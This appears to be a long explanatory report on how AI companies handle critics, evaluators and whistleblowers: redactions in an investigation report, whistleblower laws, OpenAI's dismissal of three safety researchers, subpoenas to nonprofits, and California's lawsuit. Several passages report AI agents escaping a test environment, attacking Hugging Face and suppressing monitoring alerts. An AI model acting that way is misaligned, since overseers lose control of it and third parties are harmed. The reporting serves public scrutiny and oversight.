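OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the public report, though the researchers could describe the general terms of their work. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 such quotations in the public report, so the researchers paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the internal model. The researchers stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the text. Without that statement, readers couldn't tell how serious the redactions were.

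After feedback from OpenAI, they also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone. They admit in a footnote that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators after future incidents, and that the worry influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. They stand by their main claims. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters about the same pressure, saying evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

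Anthropic's October terms would have prevented some of the redactions, since they allow the company to redact only fixed categories of information. But the researchers would still have worried that the company might not invite them back after a harsh report. A legal duty to admit investigators after a serious incident would remove most of that worry, because companies would have to let them in anyway.

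## Whether employees can criticise their own company

If a company skips a planned safety test, the engineers who skipped it know, but an outside evaluator can ask why only after learning that the test was planned. Employees often use new models before the public does, hear the arguments about whether to release them, and know which warnings their managers rejected. Even METR's embedded team at Anthropic relies partly on staff for leads.

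Employees who criticise their company also risk losing their jobs, along with shares that may be worth more than years of pay. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a researcher whom one of them calls untrustworthy may struggle to do the same work elsewhere.

### The 2024 exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. If they refused, it could cancel their vested equity, which they had already earned as part of their pay. The agreement also barred them from disclosing that it existed, so outsiders couldn't tell whether former employees were silent because they had no complaints or because they had signed.

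Daniel Kokotajlo, who left that year, refused to sign. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that he risked nearly $2 million and had little legal protection. After the news site Vox published the terms, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity, and it released most former employees from the agreement. Altman said that he hadn't known about the threat to equity and that it embarrassed him.

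In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to make four promises:

- They would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away vested pay.
- They would set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
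- They would let current and former staff raise such concerns with those bodies and the public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

OpenAI granted most of the first request when it dropped the threat to equity. California has since required the largest developers to run an anonymous channel for safety concerns, but the reports go to the company's own management and board, not to an independent organisation. Staff at several companies now criticise their employers in public, in line with the third request, though their freedom to do so still depends largely on their managers' tolerance.

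The fourth request has made the least progress. Neither California's law nor the main federal bill would protect an employee who gave confidential information to a newspaper. A company could understandably object that the employee would decide when the other channels had failed. But managers who know that nobody can safely go public have less reason to make the internal channels work.

### Dangers that break no law

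"Right to Warn" also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of law, while many of the risks it raised were legal. A chemical plant worker who reports illegal dumping can point to the rule the plant broke, but an AI researcher may have no such rule to cite.

Suppose an engineer at Larkspur, the fictional company whose managers cut a two-week safety test to three days, believes that the short test missed a serious hacking risk. She tells a state official, and Larkspur fires her. If no law specifies how long the test must last, she has reported no violation, and in most US states she would struggle to claim whistleblower protection. California requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so her position might be better if Larkspur had published a promise to test for two weeks, but the requirement also gives Larkspur a reason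 to promise less.

According to Sayidali and colleagues, federal law protects warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" to the public only when they come from government employees. Protections for private employees mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, though New York is an exception among the states. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face and warned the government.

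Under a standard based on danger, a court might have to judge a technical question on which experts disagree. Requiring the danger to be "specific" limits this problem. An engineer who says that a certain model can escape from a certain test environment has described a specific danger, but someone who says that AI may kill everyone within ten years probably hasn't, even if the prediction is right.

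### What whistleblower laws cover

The table compares California's SB 53 with the main federal bill and the European Union's arrangements. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes whom the federal bill covers, and LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026) summarises where employees could report concerns and what remedies they could win.

| | California's SB 53 | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU reporting channel and whistleblower directive |
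|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees of frontier developers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors and former staff |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Suspected breaches of the AI Act |
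| Whom they may tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with power to act | Congress, the Justice Department or their employer | The EU's AI Office or national authorities |
| Remedy | A lawsuit, a court order against retaliation, and legal costs | Reinstatement and double back pay | Depends on national law |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Pending in the Senate on 5 November 2026 | Channel open since November 2025; protection for AI Act reports due from August 2026 |

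SB 53 sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, defining it as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If a researcher expected a model to help criminals shut down one small hospital, that danger would probably fall below the threshold.

The law also leaves out many people who might notice a problem. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards critics had wanted. A safety researcher is probably covered, but a product manager who hears that the safety team lost an argument may not be. Safety staff do gain something, and other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law to report illegal conduct, so "illusion" is too strong a word. But the product manager's most useful information could easily concern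 a decision that was legal.

The federal bill would protect more people and cover smaller dangers. U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. It would protect employees who reasonably believed they were reporting a danger or violation, even if they turned out to be wrong. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force disputes into private arbitration, where the public might never hear of them.

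The bill's remedy might still leave an employee worse off. Double back pay would compensate well for several months without a salary, but Kokotajlo's $2 million was in shares. If a court counted only lost salary, a successful whistleblower could lose much more in shares than the company paid in damages. The bill also offers no reward, unlike the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for people who report securities fraud.

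In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. It was still pending in November. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes lawmakers still discussing what to add to the defence bill at the start of December. If the whistleblower protections do not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its members will have to reintroduce them.

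The European channel lets people report anonymously and exchange messages with officials. It covers only suspected breaches of the AI Act, but the act requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks from their most capable models, so a company that ignores such a risk may be breaking the law. A researcher in San Francisco could use the channel but, if fired for it, probably couldn't rely on a European court to get the job back.

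### The companies' own policies

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that none of the other companies it graded had published a full whistleblowing policy. In the October 2024 version of its main safety framework, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement terms to stop people from publicly raising safety concerns, or to hide that such terms exist.

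A published policy helps employees because they can quote it to a manager and journalists can quote it to the company. Such policies are weakest when the company gives a different reason for punishing someone. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objections to a product launch and her warnings about child safety. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her warnings had nothing to do with its decision. She denied the accusation. Outsiders can't use a policy against retaliation to work out who is right, and other employees can't tell whether it would protect them.

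### "Pacing the Frontier" and Jacob Coxon's resignation

In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to pace AI development so that safety work could catch up. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports over a thousand signatories. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who had coined this use of "pacing", counted 1,386, including herself. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, she guessed that this was 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier AI companies.

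The letter was safer to sign than most criticism because no company could easily dismiss so many people, and the signatories asked for government action without revealing anything confidential. Their bosses also came round to a similar position. Amodei and Altman endorsed pacing in September, and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with Amodei too. The letter therefore shows that employees could speak together about the industry's speed, but it is weaker evidence of what happens to an employee who alone opposes a decision managers want to keep.

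Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, took a greater personal risk when he resigned in September. He wrote on X that AI could "kill us all in a decade" and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. He later said METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had shaken him, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. By 9 October he had repeated his warning in testimony, and CBS News had called him a whistleblower in the headline of a video accompanying *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

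Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly called Coxon "correct". He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company would keep testing its models aggressively and wanted to work with the industry on the pace of new releases.

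Coxon had already given up his job, so his case can't show what Anthropic would have done if he had wanted to stay. Hubinger's case is better evidence that Anthropic's staff could say alarming things in public. But he was a well-known scientist, and a junior employee might have worried more about doing the same. He was also giving his opinion of a risk that Anthropic discusses openly. An employee who named a safety test that Anthropic had skipped would have been more useful to an outside evaluator and would probably have annoyed the company more.

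### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. Like Hubinger, Balesni had publicly said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so.

In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak also led a paper arguing that developers should preserve people's ability to check the reasoning that models write out as they work.

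By August 2026, Balesni and some colleagues had written a proposal that AI companies avoid designs that hide this reasoning. He said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also sent it to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, who had drafted a similar plan. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about the subject and that he removed company secrets first.

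Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, in which Greenblatt took part. He said he had told colleagues that METR might not get enough access. According to OpenAI, Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak and Greenblatt wrote to each other on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

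On 1 September, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that made it more capable but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened a leak investigation within weeks. Security staff called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Hindustan Times, investigators told Balesni that they suspected Greenblatt was the leaker. The investigators saw that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI fired all three in separate meetings at the same hour. Greenblatt denied being the source of any leak to The Information, and METR later hired him.

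### What OpenAI and the researchers say

OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules about sensitive information. It told NPR that each had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement that The Indian Express (2026) reproduces in full, OpenAI referred to "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. It also said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns and was "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith.

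The researchers said they were given different explanations. Korbak said that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. Both said that OpenAI leaders also mentioned the disappearing messages, which Korbak called a normal security precaution in Silicon Valley. OpenAI replied that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

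Wang said OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had once needed access for work and said she asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake. She said she reported it at once and shared it with nobody. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, but she did not explain what the problem was.

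All three researchers denied sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext. He said OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

On 8 October, the three published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety for OpenAI's board. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models, and support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety groups. They also asked for clear rules about how employees may work with those groups. In a memo to staff, an OpenAI research leader "strongly" agreed with their recommendations.

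Mowshowitz replied that OpenAI would have expressed support whether or not it meant it. He is right that the company gives up little by agreeing. Its response to the request for clear rules is a better test of its sincerity, because staff can see whether it publishes them.

### What remains unproven

OpenAI had not publicly identified the information or shown that any of the three passed it to someone who shouldn't have had it. The researchers had not shown that they were fired for their safety work. No court or regulator appeared to have ruled on the matter by early December 2026.

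The timing fits either account. Almost any company, even one that welcomed criticism, would have reason to look for a leak after a press report about a secret model design. But the three were also at the centre of arguments about model designs and outside access that could affect OpenAI's business. Both accounts could be partly true, if OpenAI found real breaches of its rules but would have overlooked them in employees who caused less trouble. Testing this would require knowing how OpenAI treated other employees who used Signal or opened messages they shouldn't have seen.

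The researchers' earlier public statements slightly favour OpenAI's account. The company had tolerated Balesni's warning about extinction and Korbak's complaint, so it probably didn't fire them for sounding alarmed. But the researchers mainly make a narrower claim, that OpenAI punished them for pressing to keep models monitorable and for working with outsiders. OpenAI's tolerance of their posts is weaker evidence against this, because talking to an evaluator might reveal secrets to a rival in a way that posting about extinction does not.

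OpenAI's vagueness counts somewhat against it. The company said it generally keeps employment matters private, which is a fair reason not to publish the details. But that doesn't explain why the three researchers, by their account, never received a written explanation of what information they were accused of mishandling. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to them directly. The company's lawyers may have advised against this in case of a lawsuit, so its silence doesn't prove that the charges were false.

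Some former employees saw a familiar pattern. In comments Mowshowitz collected, Girish Sastry, formerly of OpenAI, said the company gives vague explanations and expects people to forget. Mowshowitz also recalled Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says OpenAI fired him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. These accounts, and the case of the executive OpenAI dismissed in January, are reasons to ask for evidence this time, but they do not prove that any of the dismissals was improper.

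If the researchers sued, SB 53 might help with only part of their claim. It can protect a warning to a manager, so Korbak could argue that OpenAI punished him for raising concerns internally about monitoring. He would have to show that he reasonably believed the danger met the law's threshold and that his warning contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway. The law wouldn't protect anything he or Balesni told Greenblatt, because Greenblatt was neither an official nor a colleague at OpenAI.

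The dismissals could silence other employees even if OpenAI was right to fire all three. NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings* quotes the claim in their letter that such abrupt terminations "are chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past." Korbak said colleagues had told him they were afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable, because employees who don't know which conversation got Korbak fired can't tell which of their own conversations are safe, and may avoid all of them.

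Korbak asked AI companies to set clear rules for how staff can deal with auditors. OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research set one such rule, a list of approved contacts. This should reassure the people on the list, but it probably won't reassure their colleagues.

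## How companies treat critics they did not invite

A company can fire an employee or decline to renew an evaluator's contract. It has no such power over a student who tests ChatGPT at home, a campaign group that petitions a regulator, or a state attorney general. Their options range from publishing a finding to asking a judge to order the company to change how it operates.

### Researchers who test without permission

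A researcher who wants to find out whether a chatbot would help someone make a poison has to ask it for that help. In the company's monitoring systems, her request looks much like one from someone who intends to use the poison. Terms of service generally forbid such requests, and many also forbid attempts to get round a model's safeguards, so the company can close her account without deciding whether she meant any harm. The image-generation company Midjourney, for example, banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its software could produce near-copies of film stills, and banned him again when he opened a new account.

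A researcher could also face a lawsuit. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids unauthorised access to computers, and copyright law forbids breaking some digital locks. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But that policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and testing a chatbot for racism may not count as security research. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting people who test AI models for bias and similar harms from the rule on digital locks. This was partly because the obstacles the testers described came mostly from companies' control of accounts, which an exemption couldn't change.

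Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers for good-faith red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The proposed legal safe harbour would protect researchers who follow normal rules for disclosing flaws, such as respecting users' privacy. The paper also proposes a technical safe harbour to protect researchers' accounts, since a company that would never sue a researcher might still lock her out.

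Criminals could claim to be researchers to get the protection of a safe harbour. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let universities or other independent bodies vet researchers in advance, or offer a fair appeal to people they have banned. Vetting would probably help a professor more than someone like Southen, who would need the appeal. The paper also argues that companies' own researcher access programmes are a poor substitute for a safe harbour, because the company chooses who gets in. Even a generous safe harbour is only a company's promise, and it can't bind a prosecutor, or a film studio that objects to the images a test produces.

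Researchers who are safe from a ban still need a way to report their findings. In 2023 a team that included Google DeepMind staff found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. These experts knew how such disclosures work in computer security, but an ordinary user who noticed the same problem might have posted it online at once or told nobody.

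*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and more than 30 specialists in AI, security and law, recommends a system for handling flaws that outsiders find in AI models. People reporting a flaw would fill in a standard form giving the model's version, how to reproduce the flaw, how serious it seems and whom it could harm. Each developer would accept reports about a wide range of flaws and protect the people who sent them. A shared centre would pass reports on to other companies, because a trick that works on one model often works on others.

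By late 2025 the large developers offered parts of this, mostly for security flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic had promised not to take legal action against security researchers who followed their rules, and both ran bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses. In October 2025 Google started a separate bounty for its AI products, with rewards of up to $30,000. It covered attacks that made a product leak private data or take harmful actions, but excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. Google asked people to report those through the product's feedback button.

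Companies have a practical reason to treat security holes differently from objectionable chatbot responses. They can usually fix a security hole, but people can get a chatbot to say something objectionable in endless ways, and paying for each one would bring in a huge number of reports. This is a good reason not to pay for every report, but a weaker one for withholding legal protection from the people who send them.

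When the companies did pay for jailbreaks, they kept more control. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that could defeat GPT-5's safeguards against biological misuse. It chose the participants and required them to sign confidentiality agreements, so outside critics in effect became invited testers. The program may well have made the model safer, but the public could learn of a failure only if OpenAI disclosed it.

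None of these schemes lets a researcher force a company to fix a flaw. She has to persuade its engineers that the flaw matters, or publish and hope that customers or officials care. A safe harbour makes both easier by removing the fear of a ban.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit groups

Campaign groups make their case in public and sometimes in court, where a company has legal powers of its own. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. In a US federal lawsuit, lawyers for either side can send a subpoena to someone outside the case without first asking a judge. If that person or group objects, the lawyers must either ask the judge to enforce the subpoena or go without the evidence.

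Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit, had brought the lawsuit over its plan to become a more conventional business. Encode, a group with three full-time employees, had filed a brief supporting some of his arguments. It had also helped draft SB 53, the California AI law, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

OpenAI later published its nine requests to Encode, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI #15*. Several concerned Musk, such as any part he played in founding or funding the group, or any coordination with him, Meta or its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Others went a good deal further:

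- the name of everyone who had given Encode money, with amounts and dates
- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure, and any change to it
- all documents and communications about SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy brought the subpoena to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. The legislature was still debating SB 53. He read the subpoena as a demand for his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, and said he believed OpenAI had used Musk's lawsuit as a pretext "to intimidate their critics". According to Calvin, Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to its staff.

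Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, another small group that watches AI companies, received a similar subpoena in Oklahoma. He had organised an open letter about OpenAI's restructuring but had taken no part in Musk's case. He said OpenAI was in practice asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the restructuring. Johnston also blamed the subpoena for his group's trouble getting insurance. If he is right, the subpoena harmed the group even though no judge had ruled on whether it was proper.

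Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company was defending itself against Musk and wanted to know who was funding the groups that took his side. He called subpoenas a routine step when a third party enters a lawsuit. He said that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate a narrower request with the other side. He said that deputies often work part-time delivering legal papers, and that this one had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

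This explains some of the requests better than others. OpenAI had a fair interest in whether Musk was paying for briefs filed in his support, and lawyers often ask for more than they expect to get. But Encode's internal discussion of SB 53 had little to do with whether OpenAI had broken its promises to Musk. If Kwon's only concern was Musk's involvement with the bill, OpenAI could have asked only about that. Johnston's case is harder to explain because he hadn't joined the lawsuit. Kwon said The Midas Project had run campaigns backing Musk's opposition to the restructuring, but plenty of people who dislike Musk also opposed the restructuring.

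Another recipient, the San Francisco Foundation, adds to the suspicion. It is a large local charity that had led a petition against the restructuring, and it was an unlikely place to find Musk's money. Still, none of this proves that OpenAI meant to frighten anyone. Its lawyers may simply have suspected everyone who opposed the company during an expensive lawsuit, though that would have felt much the same to the recipients.

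Criticism also came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, then its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. He thought Musk really was out to get the company, but he warned against tactics that would make OpenAI "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", and recalled the damage its old exit agreements had done. OpenAI kept him on, and in February 2026 it disbanded his team and made him its chief futurist. No public evidence connects that change to his comments.

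OpenAI seems to have learned little from the subpoenas. Calvin said Encode objected to the demand for private communications and OpenAI never replied. Kwon said the lawyers on both sides had been civil, most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered, and the period for gathering evidence had closed. Calvin also said a magistrate judge had chastised OpenAI more broadly for how it sought evidence in the Musk case. That would support his account of the company's methods, though it isn't a ruling that the demand to Encode was unlawful.

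SB 53 became law anyway, but the subpoenas may still have had an effect. Fighting one takes a lawyer's time, and a group with three employees has little to spare. A small group deciding whether to criticise OpenAI would now have to take that into account. The subpoenas also hurt OpenAI, since Calvin's account drew far more attention to the company's lobbying on SB 53 than Encode could otherwise have attracted.

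### Money against lawmakers

Some people in the industry also try to keep critics out of office. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million in commitments. A super PAC can spend without limit on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The group's first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety bill.

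Brockman gave his own money, so OpenAI could fairly say that it was not behind the fund. That distinction may not reassure a legislator deciding whether to sponsor a similar bill. Meta was more direct and set up its own super PACs. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

Election results are a poor measure of what this spending achieves. Leading the Future backs candidates of both parties, so it was not clearly a victory or a defeat for the fund when Democrats won Congress in November 2026. A single race wouldn't show much either, because candidates win and lose for many reasons. The fund might also achieve more by making other legislators nervous than by beating Bores.

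The fate of his bill is slightly more informative. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, about a month after the fund announced its campaign against him, so the threat didn't stop the bill from becoming law. But before signing, she negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Ordinary lobbying could explain those changes as easily as fear of the fund could.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

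Unlike researchers and campaigners, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could hold up a deal OpenAI badly wanted. OpenAI began as a charity, and American states supervise charities to make sure money given for a public purpose isn't used for private profit. Delaware had a say because OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated there. In its petition, the San Francisco Foundation argued that California did too, because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets there. Delay would have been expensive, because SoftBank, the Japanese investor, could cut its planned investment by $10 billion if OpenAI didn't finish restructuring by the end of 2025.

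More than 50 organisations signed the petition, which the coalition sent to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in April 2025. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* explains that the signatories wanted him to halt the conversion until the charitable funds were back in nonprofit hands. On 5 May OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business, and credited conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. Ten days later, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the company told Bonta that it valued civic leaders' voice but that the petition advanced "serious misconceptions".

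In September Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, wrote to OpenAI's board after reports linking chatbots to suicides. According to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*, they reminded the board that its plan was "subject to review" and urged it to "amplify safety". They could do both in one letter because OpenAI still needed them not to object.

The attorneys general let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead in October 2025, with conditions. On questions of safety and security, the new company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The Safety and Security Committee, to which the three dismissed researchers later wrote, can stop the release of a model. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance. The next table compares the outcome with what campaigners had wanted.

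| What campaigners wanted | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit keeps control of the business | Granted: the OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them |
| No conversion until the charitable funds are back in nonprofit hands | Refused: the conversion went ahead |
| Protection for up to $300 billion in charitable assets | Partly granted: the Foundation received about 26% of the company, then worth about $130 billion |
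| A nonprofit independent of the company it oversees | Mostly refused: nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board |

The $300 billion was OpenAI's entire valuation when the coalition filed its petition, so the campaigners were never likely to get all of it. The overlap between the boards matters more. Most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so a Foundation director who wanted to remove the company's directors would have been proposing to remove herself and most of her colleagues from that board.

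The coalition, by then called EyesOnOpenAI, asked Bonta in May 2026 to revisit the deal because of evidence emerging at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). It wanted him to check whether the Foundation's governance provided independent oversight of the nonprofit's assets. In another letter, which ArcaMax quotes, the coalition alleged self-dealing because Altman, Brockman and two others held shares in Cerebras, a company OpenAI did business with. Shortly before the trial, OpenAI's Kwon had also sent the attorneys general a letter, which The Sacramento Bee obtained, accusing Musk and Zuckerberg of colluding against the company.

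By then Bonta had less bargaining power, because he had already given his approval. He could enforce the agreement, but its strongest safety condition concerned the release of models, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran mainly on a model OpenAI had not released.

### California sues OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta had opened a formal investigation into the attack by early September 2026. He served an investigative subpoena at the end of that month (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls.

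In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. No court had ruled on the state's allegations when Bonta filed the complaint. The state says OpenAI removes or omits safeguards when it experiments with models, although it had assured the public that it kept these tests under strict control. It also says that for weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped from the test environment.

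California claims that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The company reported these cases itself and some may have been minor, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, so the figure does not mean 80 cyberattacks. OpenAI said it had found no other incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. Without a list of the incidents, outsiders cannot judge how worrying the number is.

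California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the attorney general's office several times. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can brief investigators many times and still withhold documents they asked for. The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, and Attorney General Rob Bonta's office invited anyone with relevant information to contact it, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

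OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. He is right that other companies have had similar trouble. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins by their own systems. But other companies' problems don't answer the claim that OpenAI misled people about its precautions, because that claim depends on what OpenAI said and did.

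The state argues that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and misleading business practices. It also argues that the company's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community. Neither claim requires a special AI law, which fits Karpf's argument that officials could do more with the powers they already have. But applying a nuisance claim to AI testing is unusual, and a judge may not accept it.

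The fines might be small, depending on how a judge counts violations. California asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a judge counted each of the 80 incidents once against both defendants, the total would be about $400,000. Counting each customer whom OpenAI allegedly misled would produce a much larger total. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and wants a court order changing its practices.

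That order could matter more than the money. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, says a judge could require OpenAI to improve its monitoring of agents and add other safeguards. He also expects that discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. OpenAI could object to a request, but a judge would make the final decision on what it could withhold, which OpenAI made itself in the METR and Redwood investigation.

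### How weaker critics borrow legal power

Bonta based much of his case on other people's criticism. He quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI employees about "irreversible loss of control". He also draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, including its report in October that internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

After seeing this, a lawyer at one of OpenAI's rivals might reasonably advise the company to say less about its own agents' misbehaviour. But that would also be risky, because much of California's complaint concerns what OpenAI allegedly held back or misdescribed.

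Officials depend on critics and informants partly because they often lack technical knowledge. Pennsylvania joined fifteen other states in demanding that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack. In its announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General wrote that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July. The model had in fact escaped during internal testing. An outside researcher could have quickly corrected the error, and the difference matters for deciding which safeguards failed.

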